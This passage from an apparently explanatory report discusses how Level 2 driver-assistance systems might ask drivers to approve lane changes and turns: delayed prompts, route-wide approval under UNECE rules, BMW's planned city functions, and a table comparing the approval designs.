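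The experiment supports delaying messages when a hazard is developing, but a Level 2 car would often brake for the cut-in on its own, and a driver with less to do may cope better with a message. The simulator also controlled when the other vehicle would pull in, whereas a real workload manager has to recognise the danger from sensor data and may do so only when the prompt is already on the display. If it then interrupts the prompt, the driver may spend effort working out why it stopped, which is why earlier work cited by Teh and colleagues advises against locking a task that drivers have already begun.

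The system can't queue a proposal to overtake as it queues other messages, such as a coolant warning, because the proposal may no longer be valid 12 seconds later. In that time, a car travelling 50 km/h faster gains about 167 metres. The approaching car in the earlier example started 150 metres back, so it would already have passed, and the gap in front of it would be gone. The system therefore has to discard the old proposal and look for a new gap once the traffic has calmed down. A driver behind a lorry loses only a little time as a result.

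Delay matters more before an exit. Suppose the car is travelling at 120 km/h and the system would normally propose the lane change 1,000 metres before the exit. A delay of 12 seconds leaves 600 metres, and a delay of 21 seconds leaves 300. The driver's four seconds, three seconds of indicating and three seconds of crossing take about 333 metres, so after the longer delay the car would miss the exit or the driver would have to take over in a hurry.

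Traffic is often heaviest near junctions, where there is also the least time to delay a lane-change proposal until the driver is less busy. The system could propose lane changes for exits much earlier, before the demanding stretch begins. It should also show when it has paused its proposals, because a driver who relies on prompts may otherwise assume that no lane change is needed yet.

### Approving the route in advance

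Drivers could also approve a class of manoeuvres once, such as all lane changes and turns needed to follow the route, and separately confirm only the riskier ones. On a trip across town with ten turns, two of them across oncoming traffic, the driver would give three approvals instead of ten, one general and two specific.

UNECE treats separate turns along a route as separate manoeuvres, so under the UN rules a driver's general approval at the start does not count as confirmation of the turns that follow. If the car makes a later turn without new confirmation from the driver, the turn is system-initiated, and the manufacturer has to meet the stricter conditions for such manoeuvres.

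BMW's planned city functions come close to this design. From 2027, BMW cars in Germany are to make turns, change lanes and drive through roundabouts along the route, according to ecomento's *Auch für E-Autos* (2026). BMW expects official approval under the 02 series early that year. The functions are part of what BMW calls Symbiotic Drive, which lets drivers steer, brake or accelerate without switching the assistance off. Motor1's *BMW Takes Aim At Tesla With New Driver Assistance Tech* reports that they work only while BMW's route guidance is running and the cabin camera detects an attentive driver.

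Some steps still need a separate approval. BMWBLOG's *BMW Shows How Its City Driving Assistant Works* (2026) describes a demonstration in Munich in which the car stopped for pedestrians and, once they had crossed, waited for the driver to press the accelerator gently. The car could technically move off on its own, but BMW wanted the driver's confirmation for safety reasons. Drivers also have to keep their hands on the wheel in the city.

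BMW's iX3 moves off by itself when a traffic light turns green, provided the driver is looking at the road. If the driver is looking down at a phone, the car gives a quiet alert and waits. More is required after the car has stopped for pedestrians, when the driver must press the accelerator to drive on. The distinction makes sense, because someone may still step out after the others have crossed, and a driver pressing the accelerator already has a foot close to the brake.

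It is less clear how drivers will approve lane changes in the city. TechRadar's *Tesla forced to rename 'misleading' Full Self-Driving technology* describes gaze and steering as the trigger for automated lane changes in the 2027 system. According to ecomento, however, the lane keeping assistant uses them to recognise when a driver is leaving the lane unintentionally. TechRadar may have confused the two functions, although BMW's motorway system does use a glance as a trigger.

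In the experiment by Illgner and colleagues, the simulated car drove through green lights without asking and requested approval only at places such as roundabouts and give-way signs. Drivers who had to press a control there reported medium workload and accepted the system. Of the four versions tested, only the one that required this press and also switched the assistance off when the driver braked fell short of a "good" rating for user experience. The study did not include a car that asked before every manoeuvre, so it cannot show how much work this selective approval saves.

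A fixed list of risky manoeuvres will sometimes be wrong. Turning across an empty road in daylight can be safer than a routine motorway lane change with a car approaching at 180 km/h. The manufacturer could instead have the system request approval whenever its view is blocked or another vehicle is closing fast, but drivers would then find it harder to predict when the car will wait for their approval. They could miss problems, like the airline pilots who overlooked conflicts when the automation did more than they expected.

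General approval can also outlast the conditions in which the driver gave it. A driver who accepts the route on a dry afternoon may be in heavy rain an hour later with the same approval still in force. The system could let the approval expire when the weather or the type of road changes, but the driver would then have to answer another prompt. For manoeuvres the approval covers, an inattentive driver has no more protection than in a system that requires no approval, and depends on the cabin camera to detect the inattention. For riskier manoeuvres, the car waits for the driver to approve each one, and at a junction it can usually wait safely at the stop line.

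### The four designs compared

The table compares these designs with one that requires a button press for every manoeuvre and one that requires no approval. It assumes that drivers also use a button to answer delayed prompts and to confirm riskier manoeuvres.

| Design | Extra action demanded | Proof that the driver checked | Result of inattention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full approval | A press for every manoeuvre | Weak; the press shows only that the driver responded | The car stays in its lane or waits |
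| Glance at the mirror | Little or none, unless the driver has to hold the look | Moderate; shows where the driver looked, not what they noticed | The car usually stays in its lane, but a chance look can start a lane change |
| Veto window | None to accept, a quick response to refuse | None from silence alone | The car changes lanes unless driver monitoring prevents it |
| Prompts held back | The same press, at a calmer moment | Weak, though the driver has more attention to spare for a check | The car stays in its lane and may miss an exit |
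| Approval in advance | One general approval, then a press for each riskier manoeuvre | None for the approved class, weak for the riskier manoeuvres | The car carries out the approved class unless driver monitoring prevents it, and waits before the rest |
| No approval | None | Only what driver monitoring detects | The car goes ahead unless driver monitoring prevents it |
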